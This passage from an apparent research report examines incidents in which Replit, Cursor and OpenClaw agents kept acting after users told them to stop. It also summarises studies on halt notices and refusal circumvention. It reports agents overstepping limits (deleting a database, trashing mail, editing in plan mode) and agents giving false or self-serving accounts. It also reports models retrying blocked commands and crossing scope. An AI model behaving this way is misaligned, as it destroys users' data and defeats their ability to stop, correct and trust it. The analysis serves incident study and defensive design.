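Still, the model may have carried on without any strong tendency to finish the job. Earlier in the conversation, a request had led to an edit and a build, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. A Cursor staff member gave a similar explanation, writing that earlier actions in the thread may have confused the model and that larger contexts make this more likely. On this account, the model gave the reminder too little weight relative to everything else it had read.

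The other thread is *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*. According to the agent's write-up, the user had warned it minutes earlier about edits and commits it had made in plan mode. It then tried to install software packages. The user cancelled that command, and the agent immediately tried to use administrator rights to delete lines from a deployed file. Only the password prompt prevented the change. By this point the conversation had reached about 110,000 tokens and switched modes several times.

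The cancelled command, the visible reminder and the recent warning together left very little doubt about what the user wanted. Cancelling one command is not quite an order to stop by itself, since the user might dislike only that command.

The reminder was less strict in this session. It forbade edits but also told the model to "go ahead" if the user wanted it to begin executing the plan. The model had to judge what the user wanted, so a model that reads instructions permissively could take a complaint about broken software as a request to fix it. The reminder also required an explicit instruction, so this doesn't justify the agent's actions, but it shows how a harness can leave a model more discretion than users would expect from the label "plan mode".

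Later in the thread, the user reported watching the button change from "Plan" to "Agent" without touching it, while the agent was editing files. If the harness changed the mode before the edit, the model may have received instructions that allowed editing. If the edit triggered the change, the model had already broken the rule against editing. The user believed the mode changed first and blamed a hidden switch. In its write-up, the agent considers it more likely that the edit came first, but it has no access to Cursor's code.

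The agent's quotations from the reminders are good evidence that the text was in its context when it wrote the reports, and slightly weaker evidence that the text was there just before each forbidden edit. The same person probably wrote both threads and the report of 8 December, because all three misspell the same swear word in the same unusual way. A fault peculiar to that user's setup could therefore account for all three.

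About a week later, the user reported that the problem had gone. Claude Opus had become much more careful about what the user wanted, and models from OpenAI and Google seemed to have improved too. Three companies are unlikely to have retrained their models in the same week, so Cursor probably changed its instructions or its software. If so, the models' behaviour depended heavily on how Cursor presented the rule.

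### What the confessions are worth

Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked" when database queries came back empty. Cursor's agent blamed its "eagerness to 'help'" in one report, "debugging momentum" in another and being "solution-focused" in a third. These phrases fit the view that the models were determined to finish the job so well that readers may count them as evidence for it.

The models' own explanations of their actions are very weak evidence, because the models wrote them afterwards for angry users. A model can reread the conversation, but the conversation doesn't record the calculations that led to a particular command.

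The confessions also follow what the user has just said. In *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, the agent put most of the blame on itself in its first write-up. After the user mentioned the changing button, the agent divided the blame between the model and Cursor's software in the next one. The user called this the "big takeaway", although the agent had learned about the button from the user.

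Tests of reasoning text, which a model writes before it answers, give some idea of how far such accounts can be trusted. OpenAI checks whether that text reveals what influenced the answer. In one set of health questions, the patient suggests a diagnosis. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the suggestion but presented its conclusion as drawn independently from the clinical evidence, which hid the patient's influence. GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 on those questions, but on a set of moral questions it more often left out the influence of the user's suggested answer. If text written before the answer can omit a real influence, an explanation written after a disaster deserves even less trust.

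Models also misreport plain facts about their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into false reports, such as claiming to have completed an action or checked a result. GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements four times as often as its successor, Astra. In an internal example from the earlier system card, GPT-5.6 Sol falsely wrote in a research draft that an equation had been computed and verified. When challenged, it examined the script and found that the code assigned the expected answer instead of computing it.

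That second account was better because there was a file to check. Nobody can check whether an agent panicked.

### Halt messages in a controlled test

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents the harmless job of logging in to a server, looking up its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes, and writing a summary. After the first or second command, the harness delivered a notice telling any AI agent to stop, issue no further commands, report what it had done and return control to its operator.

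In some trials, the harness inserted this notice as a message in the conversation, and in others it added the notice to the output of a command, as a server might. Munirathinam later repeated the command-output version with a Google model, then tested six models from four companies on a simulated task.

| Where the notice appeared | Model | Mentioned the notice | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
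| Command output | GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Command output, repeat | GPT-4o-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Command output, repeat | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Tool output, simulated task | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Not given | 20 of 20 |
| Tool output, simulated task | Five other models | Not given | 8 of 100 |

The first row is the most relevant here because a notice in the conversation is the closest equivalent to a user typing "stop" under `steer`. The agents ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was essentially the rest of the job, and then mentioned the halt in their summaries, sometimes with an apology. An agent can therefore acknowledge an order, continue and apologise even when messages are delivered correctly.

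The results for command output are harder to interpret because developers train models to disregard instructions that appear in files, web pages and tool results, where attackers plant text to hijack agents. A model that ignores a halt notice in a server's output may be doing what its developer intended. The low stop rate of the five other models in the simulated task therefore doesn't show that they would ignore a user who told them to stop.

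Munirathinam's other experiments support the idea that unfinished work makes stopping harder. When a similar notice appeared as the agent connected, before it started work, GPT-4o-mini withdrew in 20 of 20 trials and GPT-4o in 15 of 20. Neither model stopped once the work was under way. But the experiments also used different tasks, and the notices differed in wording and position, so unfinished work may not be the only reason for the gap.

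This is a small study by one author, and the first row covers only 20 trials of two models that were already old in 2026. With no stops in 20 trials, the true rate of stopping could be as high as about 17%. The notice opened with a line of machine-readable code and addressed any AI agent that happened to be reading, so it looked more like an automated server notice than an order from the user who had set the task. Finishing the job also did no harm, so a model that goes on reading disk statistics after a halt might still stop deleting emails when told to.

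Gemini's results suggest that not all language models carry on. It stopped in most trials even when the notice appeared in command output, where the two OpenAI models never mentioned it. But at least three times, Gemini mentioned the notice and continued.

Other researchers have reported that some models resist being shut down before they finish a task. Critics reply that unclear instructions explain much of this resistance.

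### When the user changes the order

Most research on interruptions concerns users who change their request, not users who want everything to stop. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks, such as finding a product in an online shop or editing a software project. Partway through, a simulated user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. By default, the message arrived after 60% of the steps that an uninterrupted run had taken.

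One of the six models was Claude Opus 4.5, the model in the December session. When the user corrected a mistaken request, it completed more than half of the tasks within about 15 further actions. Without the correction, most models succeeded at almost none. When the user added a requirement, Opus 4.5 completed 91 tasks, compared with 22 without the addition. The addition turned a success into a failure in only one task.

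So Opus 4.5 can read a message during a run and change course, which makes a general inability to take in new orders an unlikely explanation for the December session. But the benchmark doesn't test outright stops. A model still has a task to finish after a correction, while a stop requires it to leave the task unfinished. If training had pushed a model towards finishing tasks, it could respond well to corrections and badly to stops. The weaker models' failures are ambiguous too, since some of the web tasks may have been too hard for them.

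Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models while they reasoned through mathematics and programming problems, in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* Accuracy fell by up to 60% when new information arrived late. About 80% of the errors after such updates came from what the researchers call self-doubt, in which the model failed to check the new information and use it in its answer.

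The researchers also tried forcing models to end their reasoning early. Some then continued reasoning inside the answer, which could become up to ten times as long. This resembles an agent that carries on after being told to stop, but the models had no tools and no user to disobey. The result is better evidence that work already in the context weakens the effect of a late message. On the easier mathematics problems, adding a short instruction removed the loss of accuracy that followed updates, so this weakness also depends partly on how the harness presents the message.

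### Obeying limits and refusals

Developers' own tests are larger, but they mostly measure whether a model follows a restriction, such as a warning or a refusal. Auto-review, a feature of OpenAI's Codex, comes closest to testing whether a model obeys an order to stop. A second model checks certain risky commands before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to try anything substantially similar.

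OpenAI started each trial just after such a refusal. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of trials, nearly always by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of trials, it exploited gaps in the review system's configuration. GPT-6 Astra made no such attempts. In a separate test with warnings and access errors, circumvention was much more common, though most of those situations were low-stakes.

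| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around an Auto-review refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Took a destructive action in office tasks | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| The same, with written rules on asking for approval | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last two rows suggest that written rules in the model's instructions can work, despite the failures in the Cursor threads. The office tasks used ambiguous requests and confusingly similar files to provoke mistakes, but GPT-5.6 Sol took no observed destructive actions once it was given rules on when to ask for approval. OpenAI acknowledges that this result in one set of tests doesn't mean the model will obey every rule elsewhere.

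Anthropic has tested how models act when they resume a session at the point where an agent had gone wrong. *Claude Code*, a page of notes on those tests, describes coding sessions that testers selected because they contained destructive actions. Claude Opus 4.6 acted destructively again in roughly 40% to 48% of attempts, and Mythos Preview did so less often. The model therefore usually did something else, even with an identical context. A single incident can show that a model can ignore an order, but a user who replayed the December session might well see the agent obey.

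A model can also get good results because it recognises that it is being tested. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, warned that GPT-6 Astra is unusually aware of being evaluated and might behave better for that reason. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its results.

The UK's AI Security Institute, an outside tester, got a worse result for the same model. It tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises with OpenAI's usual safeguards switched off, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people install) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the difference may come from skill, since a more capable model completes more of the attacks it starts.

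The institute's description of Astra's reasoning is more relevant to stop orders than the rates are. In some runs, Astra's reasoning described an action as outside the permitted scope, and the model took it anyway on the grounds that it was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. Text produced during a run is much better evidence than a later confession, although it too can leave out influences on the model's behavior. This reasoning is the most direct evidence that a model can take account of a limit and then cross it. However, the institute noted that awareness of the simulation may have affected the results, and no user was telling the agent to stop.

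The tendency can also return after a developer has reduced it. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had followed human instructions less well than GPT-6 Astra in tests, according to Helsinki Times' *OpenAI cancels new model release over safety concerns*. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and tried to use outside tools even when that could be unsafe. In some tests it also failed to report its actions accurately, according to Rai (2026) in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. The press accounts give no rates and mention no test in which a user ordered the model to stop.

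Reports on GPT-6.1 Astra offer some support for the training explanation. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", in which a model leaves a task unfinished, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. The two changes appeared together, but that doesn't prove that one caused the other, and OpenAI has yet to identify the cause. It plans to investigate and to use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

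## Which explanation fits which case

The four cases probably don't share a cause. In Yue's case, one explanation seems to account for how the deletions began and another for why they continued. An investigator with access to the records could tell the explanations apart by asking four questions:

1. Did the stop enter the model's input before its next call?
2. Was the user's earlier prohibition still in that input?
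3. Did the model issue a new tool call after reading the stop, or did an old one finish?
4. Could the order be read as permitting what the agent did?

If the harness had not yet passed the user's stop message to the model, the model cannot have disobeyed it, however many new commands it issued. The wording of the message matters only if the model read it.

The answer to the third question can be misleading because a model takes a few seconds to write a tool call, and the user may type "stop" during that time. The harness may then launch the command after the stop, even though the model started writing it before. To rule this out, the investigator needs to know when the model call began as well as when the command started.

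A Stop button does not require the model to read anything, so the investigator first asks whether the harness received the signal and what it stopped. If the harness then calls the model again, the harness is at fault for any new command.

### The cases against the questions

In the table, "shown" means a published image, log or admission establishes the answer. "Likely" means the evidence favours the answer but depends on one party's account or on an assumption about settings. "Unknown" means the evidence fits either answer.

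| Case | Did the stop reach the model in time? | Was the earlier prohibition still in the input? | New tool call or old one? | Did the wording permit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No stop to deliver. Lemkin was apparently away. | Unknown. The order was in `replit.md`, but the prompt is not public. | Likely new. The freeze came before the command. | Likely no. The file required his permission for any change. |
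| Cursor, December 2025 | Likely yes. The agent reportedly acknowledged the order. | Unknown. The report is inconsistent about whether plan mode was on. | Likely new. The report puts `pkill` after the acknowledgement. | Likely in part. Killing duplicate tests may have been allowed, but starting processes was not. |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Likely no. The default setting held messages until the run ended. | Likely no. Yue blames compaction, and experiments reproduce the loss. | Likely new, but issued without the model having read her orders. | Shown: no. The screenshot records "STOP OPENCLAW". |
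| Cursor, June 2026 | Unknown. The logs don't show whether the button's signal arrived. | None reported. | Unknown. A running command could explain a late commit but not a restart. | No wording to interpret. The user pressed a button. |

Only one of the thirteen answers counts as shown, and it concerns the wording of a message.

At Replit, nobody tried to interrupt the command, so the message queue and in-flight work can't explain the deletion. Either the freeze instruction was no longer in the agent's input, or it was and the agent violated it. In Fast Company's account, quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, Lemkin told the agent to freeze the code and then returned to find the records erased. If so, the freeze was one of the last things he had typed, so compaction is somewhat less likely to have removed it. But the account leaves out how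 long he was away, and an agent that worked for hours could have filled its context after he left. It also leaves out the task he had last given the agent, which might explain why it was querying the database.

The explanation that best fits the December session is that the model read the order and carried on. However, all three "likely" answers come from the agent's own report, so a mistake in its sequence of events could undermine all of them. According to the report, several commands sent to the remote machines also hung or timed out, and the agent kept trying variations. A command that times out on the user's side can still be running on the remote machine, so some of the activity after "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" might have been earlier commands taking effect late. That explanation is less convincing for `pkill`, which according to the report was a new step taken after the acknowledgement.

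Yue's agent may have started deleting for a reason other than compaction. CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile* reports that she had also encouraged the agent to be proactive. If both instructions were in its input, the model might have given more weight to that encouragement than to the order to wait. The detail is second-hand, taken from press coverage, and CoClaw dates her post three days earlier than Willison does. If the encouragement also applied to the toy inbox, the agent still waited there. Compaction remains the more likely reason the deletions started, and they more likely continued because the order to stop wasn't delivered.

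The June complaint can't be assigned to any one explanation. In-flight work explains a late commit, but the user also described the agent starting again. One possible reason for a restart comes from *Stopping the agent when it is paused at a terminal command*, where a user recalled that Cursor had removed a button for rejecting a command and proposing an alternative, and had told users that Stop did effectively the same thing. If a harness treats Stop as the rejection of one command, the run may continue, and the model will then choose another step without disregarding an instruction. But nothing in the June thread shows that the user pressed Stop while a command was awaiting approval.

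Larger collections of reports have the same difficulty. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) covers 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 56 of them, the model had not followed an instruction. The researchers classed the instruction as ignored in 38 of these and as removed by compaction in 28, so at least ten fall into both categories.

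These counts suggest that both failures are fairly common among published reports, but the split between them is less certain than it looks. Most of the material came from GitHub issues, social media and forums, where users seldom post the exact text the model received. The list of causes also has no entry for orders that the harness delivered late. Such orders look ignored to the user, so some of the 38 may have been delivery failures.

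### The records that would settle it

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep timestamped inputs and outputs for the model and each part of the harness. Separate records help distinguish model faults from harness faults, which can look the same to the user. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) similarly sorts test-run records by whether the model, the harness or the test itself produced them.

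Three records would resolve most of the unknowns in the table:

- a harness log with the time each message arrived and the time the harness added it to a prompt
- the exact input of every model call, including the first one after compaction
- the start and end times of each model call and each process

Suppose, with invented times, that a user types "stop" at 6:02:10 and an email disappears at 6:02:50. If the harness did not add the message to a prompt until 6:05, the message reached the model too late. If the command that moved the email started at 6:01:55, it was already running when the user typed "stop". But if the harness delivered the message at 6:02:20 and the model then issued the command, the model carried on after receiving the message. Someone has to search the text of the prompt to find out whether an earlier prohibition was missing, because timestamps can't show that.

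In Yue's case, most of this should be in the transcript that OpenClaw saves. The transcript would contain her private mail, which is a good reason not to publish it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports include redacted logs, and a transcript with names and addresses removed would be enough here.

In the Replit case, the prompt that led to the database command is missing. The text of Lemkin's last request would also help answer the fourth question.

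Cursor's staff requested evidence in December 2025, but none of it appears in the thread. The request IDs could have led staff to the session, but only if the user had Privacy Mode off. A screenshot would have been less useful because it might not show when a command started. Another thread described the software leaving plan mode by itself, so the best record of the mode would be its setting at each model call.

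Staff can sometimes learn a good deal about a case from a request ID. In *Agent ignoring stop button and calls to stop in the chat*, the user supplied one, and a staff member replied with the agent's words and its next task. The user's post had quoted neither, so the staff member presumably found them in the session log.

In the June 2026 case, staff had two request IDs but reported only that the requests had "completed normally". Cursor's logs did not capture when the user pressed Stop, so even a full list of tool calls would not settle the case. The promised screen recording might show the press and the changes that followed, but it may not show which process made them.

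Logs may also disappear before anyone asks for them. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, according to Ezell and colleagues, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored by default. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing everything for an initial period, which developers can extend if an incident needs investigation. After a failed stop, the product could extend storage automatically whenever a tool call follows an abort command, since both the user and the vendor then have reason to want the record.

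The model's reasoning text would help most with the December case, because the part just before the `pkill` command might show which meaning of "run" the model was using.

### Whether the cause matters if nothing enforced the stop

Some users think the diagnosis doesn't matter, because in each case the agent could still do damage when the user wanted it to stop. Lemkin made this argument when he complained that nobody could enforce a code freeze on Replit. On this view, a written instruction can't prevent an agent from changing code, so permissions should. The Register also quotes him insisting that test and production systems must be cleanly separated and asking Replit to "make the guardrails better".

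Replit largely accepted the argument. According to Tom's Hardware, Masad said the company had started to separate development and production databases automatically, to prevent such deletions "categorically". He also said it was working on a mode for planning and chat only. Separate databases protect the live data whether or not the agent becomes more obedient, because the same command, issued for the same mistaken reason, would have emptied a test copy instead.

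Permissions could have protected Yue's mail too. She had asked for suggestions, which the agent could have made with read-only access. Her inbox would then have stayed intact even if compaction removed her instruction and the queue held all her orders. She wanted the agent to get her approval before deleting anything, but that condition existed only as a sentence in the chat.

Plan mode is another good candidate for enforcement, because "change nothing" takes little judgement to apply. *PLAN mode is utterly broken and should be removed (another new problem)*, one of the December write-ups, raises the idea of making tools that write files return errors in that mode. *Another PLAN-mode disaster* recommends that the model treat the restriction as absolute and ask when in doubt. The first proposal is better. The model in the second thread had just received an explicit reminder and edited a file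 anyway, so another rule addressed to the model offers little protection.

But the cause still matters to whoever has to fix the product. Zhong and colleagues point out that a better model cannot follow an instruction that compaction has removed from its context. Changing OpenClaw's queue to `steer` gets an instruction to the model sooner but does not make the model obey it. A developer who guesses the cause wrong may retrain a model that never received the instruction, which would not help the next user stop it.

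The main objection to relying on permissions is that an agent saves its user much less work if it asks before each command. Zhong and colleagues note that a session can produce hundreds of requests. Users then approve them blindly or turn them off. In 80 of the 290 reports, automatic approval contributed to the misuse. In 31, the request included too little information about what the command would do. For instance, a user who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever code is in that script.

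Cursor's staff advised the June user to require approval for every action and said this would prevent any late actions. But an approved command can still finish after the user presses Stop. The user replied that the advice did not resolve the underlying problem.

Permissions also have gaps. Zhong and colleagues found 77 reports in which agents could use the shell to bypass a rule on the harness's own tools. In one example, an agent used `rm` after the harness had blocked its built-in delete tool. Another 52 reports involved filters that checked a command's text but missed its effect. Users also turn off protections that block work they want done. One Cursor user switched off deletion protection so that the agent could clear duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

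Even a permission system without gaps can't ensure that an agent deletes only the right things. An agent that clears out spam must be able to delete mail, so the safety of the rest of the inbox depends on the model choosing correctly and complying when the user objects. In the December session, a permission rule could have kept the agent off the second machine entirely. On the first machine, the user wanted the agent to make repairs without starting any tests, but an agent that can repair a test system from the command line can usually start the tests too. Narrower permissions might have helped, but someone would have had to write them for that job.

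So the two sides' arguments are strongest for different kinds of orders. The harness should enforce a total freeze, because it can block every write whatever the user's reason. An order that allows some changes and forbids others still depends on the model obeying it, with permissions to limit the damage when it doesn't.

Zhong and colleagues propose reducing the number of approvals with YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's files that holds every change in a separate area until the user accepts or discards it. While the agent works, YoloFS prompts the user for permission only when the agent tries to reach files that the user's rules do not yet cover. In 8 of 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before, with fewer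 interruptions for the user.

With such a layer, a late stop does much less harm, because the user can discard whatever the agent did in the meantime. It would suit the June complaint, where the changed files and the commits were on the user's own machine. It would not have blocked the command that emptied Replit's live database, and it would not have restored Yue's mail from the trash, because neither was a change to local files. It also can't restart a test that the agent has killed halfway through.

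## How users regained control and recovered their data

None of the four users had a layer like YoloFS that could discard an agent's changes after a late stop. They had to end the work with the controls available to them and repair the damage from whatever backups or history existed. The record of how they did this is patchy:

| Case | What ended the agent's work | What the user recovered |
|---|---|---|
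| Replit, July 2025 | The command had finished before Lemkin noticed | The database, through a rollback |
| Cursor, December 2025 | Not recorded | The files on one machine; the other still needed manual repair |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Yue killed the processes on her Mac mini | Not recorded |
| Cursor, June 2026 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

Yue's case is the only one in which the user named a specific step and reported that it stopped the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* also reports that this step stopped the agent, but only after it had deleted a large part of the inbox.

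The December agent eventually stopped running commands and wrote an incident report at the user's request. The thread doesn't show whether the user pressed Stop first or the agent ran out of repairs to try. The last step the June user reported was archiving the conversation, and the unwanted file came back once more after that. The user had also become afraid to open Cursor, so the file may have not returned again only because the program was closed.

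### What to do first

Together, the cases support first sending the abort command that the harness recognises, then ending the agent's process on the machine that runs it. The user should next check for background commands and restarted sessions, and only then question the agent.

The abort command is the first step because it takes a second and works from a phone. OpenClaw's `/stop` also clears waiting messages and stops helper agents. Since February 2026, OpenClaw has accepted more ordinary phrases as stop commands. According to *Slash commands*, the Gateway (the background program that connects the agent to chat apps) handles such commands only when the message contains nothing else.

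`/stop` may leave a shell command running. OpenClaw's agent runs shell commands through a tool called `exec`. If a command hasn't finished within ten seconds by default, `exec` moves it to the background and returns a session ID to the model, according to OpenClaw's *Background Exec + Process Tool* (April 2026). The agent's run can then continue or end while the command keeps running. OpenClaw's help page gives a separate instruction for ending these commands, `process action:kill` followed by the session ID, which implies that the stop phrases don't end them.

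Suppose, in the invented mailbox, that one script trashes 20 emails every 30 seconds. After ten seconds it has trashed about seven and moves to the background. The user sends `/stop` after 65 seconds. This ends the run, but the script continues until it runs out of old mail or reaches `exec`'s default limit of 1,800 seconds. By that limit, it could have trashed 1,200 emails.

The help page advises users to ask the agent to run the kill command. This is risky when the agent has just ignored several orders, because the user has to start a new run and trust the model to issue only that command. If the background command is deleting things, ending it directly on the host is safer.

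The same word can have a different effect in another product. In Hermes, `/stop` kills all running background processes, according to Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference*.

### Ending the process and checking for leftovers

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* is a guide for people who suspect a break-in, but its first step also suits a runaway agent. The user stops the macOS app if it supervises the Gateway, and otherwise terminates the Gateway process. Supervising programs commonly restart whatever they supervise, so a user who kills only the Gateway may find that it restarts. Yue avoided this problem by killing everything. She could have done so without running to the Mac mini if she had set up remote login from her phone.

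Some programs may keep running even after the user ends the harness. *OpenClaw Tmux Persistent Process*, a user-written add-on on ClawHub, runs programs in tmux, a tool that keeps terminal sessions open after the program that started them has closed. According to the add-on's description, restarting the Gateway kills `exec`'s background commands but not programs in tmux. The description is a weak source because it promotes the add-on, but tmux is designed to keep programs running. The user should therefore list the processes still running on the machine. If the agent had a remote connection, as in the December case, the user should check every machine it could reach.

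A message from the user can also restart a session. In *Agent broke my project*, a Replit user abandoned a new feature after 40 minutes and tried to roll it back. Each time the user typed something, the agent resumed work on the feature. The report is unverified but plausible, because the old task is still in the conversation when a new message starts a run.

Questions are best left until last, because even "Why did you delete that?" gives the model another chance to act, and a model that apologizes may also try to repair the damage. If the product allows it, the user should remove the agent's write access before asking.

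An agent's answers may also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues used public reports of damaged or leaked files to record how the agent reacted. Among reports where the reaction was known, the agent carried on as though nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. One of the false accounts included invented recovery steps.

Yue killed the processes before questioning the agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*. With the processes stopped, a slow or false answer could do little harm.

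### Cutting off access

In OpenClaw's guide, the user stops the Gateway, then closes its network exposure, restricts who can message the agent and replaces any leaked passwords and tokens. These steps keep intruders away from the agent, but a user with a runaway agent needs to block the agent's access to an account.

Yue might have been able to stop the deletions by revoking OpenClaw's access to her mailbox, because every deletion had to go through her mail provider, and account settings are usually reachable from a phone. She has not mentioned trying this, and none of the other three users reported doing anything similar. Unlike a message to the agent, revoking access could also have stopped a script that was already running. Replacing the key that the harness uses to call the model would be less effective, since a deletion script doesn't need the model once it has started.

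Revoking an agent's access to an online account does not protect files on the user's own disk. In the June case, the user would have had to quit Cursor and end any processes it left running.

### The rollback that the agent called impossible

Lemkin recovered his database with a rollback that the agent had told him was impossible. SaaStr blames the false answer on the agent's lack of access to Replit's documentation about backups, and believes the answer nearly prevented the recovery.

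Accounts of the method differ slightly. According to SFist, Replit confirmed that the database was restored from a backup and attributed the agent's claim to "hallucination". The accounts probably describe the same event, since Masad had written that Replit kept backups and offered a one-click restore of the whole project.

Replit's documentation at the time, which The Stack quotes, warned that this kind of rollback discarded all changes made after the chosen checkpoint (a saved state of the project), along with the "AI conversation context". A user who rolls back immediately may therefore lose good work and the agent's record of what went wrong. Saving a copy of the conversation and the current files first can help preserve both.

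Users should also check whether a rollback worked. The user in *Agent broke my project* got a message that the rollback had finished, but the unfinished feature was still there. Rolling back through git did not help either.

Many users fare worse than Lemkin. In 40% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could establish whether recovery was possible, the loss was at least partly permanent. The damage took substantial effort to repair in another 29% and was easy to repair in the remaining 31%. People are more likely to report serious incidents than minor ones, so these figures probably overstate how often data is permanently lost.

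### The repairs that made recovery harder

The agent's first mistake in the December session, deleting logs, was easy to undo with `git restore`, which brings back files from the last saved version. According to the agent's report in *Catastrophic damage and chaos IN PLAN MODE*, this command recovered the files on the first machine.

But the agent had tried other repairs first, including commits with titles such as "Snapshot current run" and "Merge uncommitted log files". At one point, four commits existed only in the local copy of the project and 15 only in the shared copy. The simple command doesn't fix this, so someone has to work out which commits contain real work, combine the two histories and discard the rest.

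The second machine was still in this state when the agent wrote its report. The agent recommended manual intervention, but the thread does not show whether the user intervened. The user could probably still restore the log files from Git, but Git could not recover results that the interrupted test had not yet saved.

The agent itself said it should have stopped at the first unexpected result and waited for the user. What happened supports this, because the commits complicated recovery more than the original deletion had. A user in the same position should stop the agent before it attempts a repair, copy the damaged folder, and run `git status` to see what has changed. The user can then decide whether to let the agent help.

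### What happened to Yue's mail

Nobody has reported whether Yue got her emails back, but she probably could have, because the agent's commands moved them to the trash. Gmail users can restore messages from the trash for 30 days, according to Google's *Restore a user's permanently deleted email*. If the episode took place on 22 or 23 February, she had until about 25 March to restore them.

Restoring the messages could still have been tedious, because Yue would have had to separate those the agent had trashed from those she had deleted herself. The agent's cut-off date and its list of messages to keep would have helped her tell them apart.

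Recovering data from the trash depends on the agent not having emptied it. None of the commands Willison quotes from her screenshot does so, but he quotes only a few.

### Replit's separate databases

The separate databases that Masad announced on 20 July 2025 were in beta that month, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Lemkin called the changes "mega improvements". Two days later he warned that agents "cannot be trusted" and that users must know exactly what data they can touch, but he kept using the app. The coverage does not record whether Replit paid the refund that Masad had promised him, or what the company's postmortem found.

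Every Replit app now has two databases, according to Replit's *Development and production*. The agent can edit the development database but cannot modify the production one, which it reads through a read-only copy. If the agent removes a table during development, the change reaches the production database only when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval before applying them.

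The protection took longer to reach some users. Under Replit's old system, a copied app and the original shared one database, which their published versions also used. Replit did not shut down these shared databases until 8 June 2026, nearly eleven months after Lemkin's loss. The protection covers only the production database that Replit manages. If a user has connected the app to an outside database and stored the login details in the project, the agent may be able to write to that database.

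Separating the development and live databases has also changed how recovery works on Replit. Rolling back to a checkpoint, which recovered Lemkin's data, now restores the code and the development database but not the live one, so it would not bring back deleted customer records. Replit's *Data recovery* describes a separate tool for live data, which can return the database to any second in the past seven days by default.

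The separate tool replaces the live data with an older version, so anything customers entered after the restore point disappears. Users can then restore an even earlier version but not a later one. They can also turn the tool off, which would leave them with only daily backups, if they had scheduled any.

### Replit's planning mode

On 5 September, about seven weeks after the deletion, Replit (2025) announced Plan mode, the planning mode Masad had promised. Its present form is unclear because Replit's documentation describes two versions. According to *Plan mode*, users select a switch in the chat box to discuss the project "without modifying your project's code or data". But *Plan vs build mode* describes planning "without a separate mode" and advises users to say explicitly if they want only a plan.

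If the second description is current, a user who wants no changes must again rely on the model to follow a typed instruction, as Lemkin did.

SaaStr doubted from the start that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze. This doubt was reasonable, because a freeze is supposed to last until the user lifts it, while a mode restricts the agent only while it is switched on. In *New agent Build & Plan modes*, another user asked Replit's agent whether Plan mode was certain to prevent changes. The agent answered that it was "NOT 100% guaranteed", and the user decided the mode was too dangerous to use.

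The agent's answer is poor evidence because it was based on the lack of an absolute guarantee in the documentation, and Replit's agent had already misled Lemkin about another of the product's features. The user's question was still sensible, since the *Plan mode* page describes what the mode is for but not what would block a write if the model attempted one.

### Cursor's settings and the refund

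In *Cursor Agent is acting uncontrollably after prompts are stopped*, Cursor's staff gave the June user two settings and two ways to recover files. The first setting is a run mode called Allowlist, which requires approval for every terminal command, including a commit, if the list of permitted commands is empty. A staff member called switching away from the "Run Everything" mode "the single biggest change you can make". The second setting, File-Deletion Protection, requires approval before the agent deletes a file.

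The two settings work best together, but even with both on, an agent could still rewrite a file without asking, unless another setting prevents it. File-Deletion Protection does not stop an agent from overwriting a file with useless content, and an empty allowlist applies to terminal commands, not to the editor's own tools for changing files.

For recovery, staff recommended Cursor's checkpoints, which return files to their state before the agent's changes. Cursor's *Plan mode* describes a similar Revert button on earlier chat messages. If the agent has committed its changes, the user can run `git revert`, which undoes an old commit by adding a new one, or `git reset`, which moves the project back to an earlier commit. `git revert` is usually safer because it keeps the history, while some forms of `git reset` erase uncommitted work. Staff advised making a backup first if in doubt.

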